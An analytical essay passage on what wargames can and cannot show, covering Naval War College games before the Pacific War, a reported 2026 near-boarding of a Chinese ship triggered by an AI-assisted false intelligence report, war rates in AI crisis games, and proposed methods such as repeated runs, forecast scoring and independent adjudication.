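Between the world wars, the US Naval War College repeatedly gamed a war with Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said that nothing in the war had surprised him except the kamikazes, Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed into ships. The Hoover Institution panel's introduction cites this remark as evidence that the games had covered the conflict thoroughly.

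The games taught players that a quick dash across the Pacific would probably end badly, and the navy instead fought its way from one island group to the next. But Nimitz's remark leaves out other surprises. At the Battle of Savo Island in August 1942, Japanese ships attacked at night and destroyed four Allied heavy cruisers in under an hour. They carried a torpedo with a far longer range than the Americans thought possible. No umpire could have given the opposing side this weapon, because nobody at the college knew it existed.

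The games missed the kamikazes for a different reason than they missed the torpedo. The college knew about aircraft and about men willing to die, so a red player could have proposed the tactic, but apparently nobody thought of it. Someone might eventually have done so if the officers had played more games, but more games would not have revealed the torpedo, because the rules for torpedoes contained only what the Americans already believed.

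Games about advanced AI can fail in both ways. An imaginative player may think of a new way to exploit a known system, but if everyone involved misunderstands what an AGI could do, every run of the game will repeat the mistake.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

One of the few real confrontations involving AI that can be compared with these games occurred in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. An intelligence report falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), a commentary in The Intercept, describes the case based on a CNN investigation, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

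Schuler (2026) explains in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format, which apparently made them look like any other report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation.

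CNN had four unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command's Pacific branch answered its questions. The later articles repeat CNN's account without independently confirming it. One source thought the episode had "almost started a war", but this is a judgement about what Beijing would have done. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks until inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found none. China was furious, but there was no war. The accusation did not involve AI, so this kind of false report can arise without a chatbot.

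Neither the CSIS nor the RAND games included this route to a confrontation. In the CSIS experiment, the AI belonged to the rival, and in RAND's exercises an expert briefed the players on the threat from AI. In the real event, commanders acted on their own side's report and do not seem to have known at first that AI had helped to produce it. The case fits Rautenbach's August 2025 warning about excessive trust in AI advice, but that warning did not come from a game.

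Somebody checked the report in time, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that such checks usually work, because errors that nobody notices rarely become news. According to CNN's sources, cited in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no common procedure for catching them.

Researchers could adapt the proposed experiment on false missile warnings to this case. If teams asked for the underlying evidence more often when a report was labelled as written with AI help, such labels would be an easy precaution for armed forces to try.

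### The share of games that end in war

Many games about AI end in war, but their outcomes depend heavily on the rules and players, so the share that end in war does not measure the probability of a real one. Rates of nuclear use, for example, range from zero in the RAND social scientists' four rounds to 8% at MIT, about 73% in SIGNAL and 95% in Payne's tournament between language models.

Most games also begin with a crisis already under way. Suppose 30% of games about a blockade of Taiwan end in war, and the chance of a blockade in any year is 5%. Even if the players behave exactly as real leaders would, the yearly risk of war from a blockade is only 1.5%.

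A yearly risk of 1.5% is probably still too high, because designers tend to choose dangerous versions of a crisis. If only one blockade in five would begin as badly as the one in the game, and the rest would lead to war 5% of the time, the overall chance of war after a blockade would be 10% and the yearly risk would be 0.5%. The same games are therefore compatible with a 30% chance of war after a blockade that begins as badly as the game's, and with a yearly risk of either 1.5% or 0.5%, depending on numbers that the games do not provide.

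Games can be more useful for comparing risks than for estimating their size. If war occurs in 30% of runs without a hotline and 15% of runs with one, a hotline may well reduce the real risk of war even though both percentages are wrong, provided that leaders would react to it as the players did.

### Insight instead of prediction

Experienced designers generally accept that games do not predict events. The naval analyst Peter Perla, in *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), recommends them for exploring problems and finding questions, not for calculating outcomes. Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College argued in 2006 that a game can indicate how the parts of a poorly understood problem fit together but cannot prove what will happen. Schneider made a similar point about Sigma, telling the Hoover Institution audience that a game's quality does not depend on whether it predicted the future accurately.

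The defence that wargames offer insight rather than prediction is fair, and it applies to failures as well as successes. Leaving out a secret torpedo is not a good reason to dismiss the Naval War College's games. But an insight is only worth having if something could show it to be mistaken, and this defence could also protect any game from criticism. A game's defenders can credit the players with insight into the danger if war follows, and say the game was never a prediction if it doesn't.

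Many insights from wargames are claims about what would happen under certain conditions. Sigma's players concluded that gradual bombing would not stop North Vietnam from supporting the war in the South. Washington then bombed gradually, and the North sent more troops and supplies. If the North had stopped sending them, that would have been strong evidence against the players' conclusion. The war did not test LeMay's view that a massive campaign at the start would have succeeded, so Sigma's success in predicting the effect of gradual bombing should not settle whether he was right.

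Claims that something is possible are harder to refute. For example, twenty years without an attack would not disprove the suggestion from Intelligence Rising that even a safe AI could provoke a rival to attack. A critic could still challenge one of the steps, for instance by showing that outsiders could not know the AI was safe. If the attack depended on that knowledge, the sequence would be much less plausible.

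An insight from a wargame may also come entirely from its rules. Replaying the RAND mathematicians' game with equal effects for first strikes and retaliation would have tested this. If players had stopped opening with hydrogen bombs, the earlier games had mainly shown the effects of a rule that favored striking first, but if they had continued, that advantage was not the explanation.

It also helps to compare players' conclusions with those of people who haven't played. CIA analysts, for example, came to doubt that bombing would win the war without playing the game. When outsiders give the same answer as players, the game may have made the players more certain or helped them remember the point, but it did not produce a new insight. Organisers could check this easily by giving the scenario to a second group of experts and asking them to write down their conclusions without playing.

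### Remedies and the evidence for them

Some direct evidence suggests that role-playing can improve predictions. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green published a comparison of three ways to predict the outcomes of real but disguised conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute. People who read the description and used their judgement were right 28% of the time, game theorists 37% and groups who acted out the roles 64%. This is encouraging for role-playing, which RAND's social scientists preferred to the mathematicians' approach. But there were only six conflicts, the participants chose from a short list of outcomes, and none of the conflicts was a nuclear crisis or a race to build a new technology, so the 64% figure can't be assumed to hold for games about AGI.

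The most common proposal for improving wargames is to repeat a simpler game, changing one thing at a time. Rautenbach expects this to allow dozens or even hundreds more runs than a traditional game. An experiment of this kind by Schneider and colleagues has already cast doubt on the expectation that leaders who might lose control of their nuclear weapons would use them early.

According to Emery, RAND's Robert Specht had recognised by the 1950s that realistic games are hard to repeat and that easily repeated games leave out much of the world. Organisers can reduce this problem by using both kinds. For example, an open-ended game could reveal that players distrust an AI's warning, and a short experiment could then test whether the distrust changes what they do. The Sigma games partly substituted for controlled repetition, because different players kept reaching similar conclusions under different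 scenarios and rules. This makes it less likely that one odd scenario produced the result, but it offers less protection against an error that all the games shared, such as a mistaken estimate of the Viet Cong's endurance.

Published rules let outsiders find such errors. Because Payne published the scoring for his tournament, readers can judge how far it encouraged nuclear use. The mathematicians' table survived in RAND's archive, so readers can check it in a similar way 70 years later. Organisers of games that use real war plans cannot always publish their rules, but they could give them to a reviewer with a security clearance and publish how often the umpires overruled the rules.

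Recording players' predictions before and after a game would show whether playing improves their judgement or only increases their confidence. Suppose a player thinks before a game that a bombing campaign has a 60% chance of failing, and afterwards puts the chance at 90%. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The player's error falls from 0.16 to 0.01 if the campaign fails, but rises from 0.36 to 0.81 if it succeeds. One forecast proves little, but researchers could see whether the game had helped by comparing players with a similar group who did not play, over many questions.

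Scoring predictions works well in other kinds of forecasting. In a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, researchers found that brief training and teamwork made forecasts of world events more accurate, and that past scores could identify the best forecasters. Those questions usually had answers within about a year. Nobody can score a forecast about the end of an AGI race yet, but wargame players could predict earlier events in such a race, such as whether a government will restrict a model's release or whether two laboratories will report thefts of their model weights.

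The use of independent adjudicators has the least evidence behind it. The case for it is strong, since the facilitators of Intelligence Rising sometimes ruled differently on similar moves and Millennium Challenge's sponsor restricted the team that was beating its own. But organisers usually choose the outside adjudicators, who bring their own assumptions. In a useful trial, the sponsor and a critic would each appoint a panel to judge the same 50 moves, and neither panel would know which result the sponsor wanted. Independence would matter a great deal if the sponsor's panel consistently favoured Blue, but if the two panels mostly agreed, money might be better spent on more games.

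None of these measures obliges anyone to act on the results. Sigma's organisers repeated their games, varied the scenarios and brought in senior officials, but critics could still complain afterwards that the design was biased. Organisers might make a sponsor more likely to act on the results by asking the sponsor to approve the rules beforehand and write down which result would change the plan. LeMay, for example, would have had to say before the first move how much damage he expected bombing to do, and what he would conclude if the North kept fighting.
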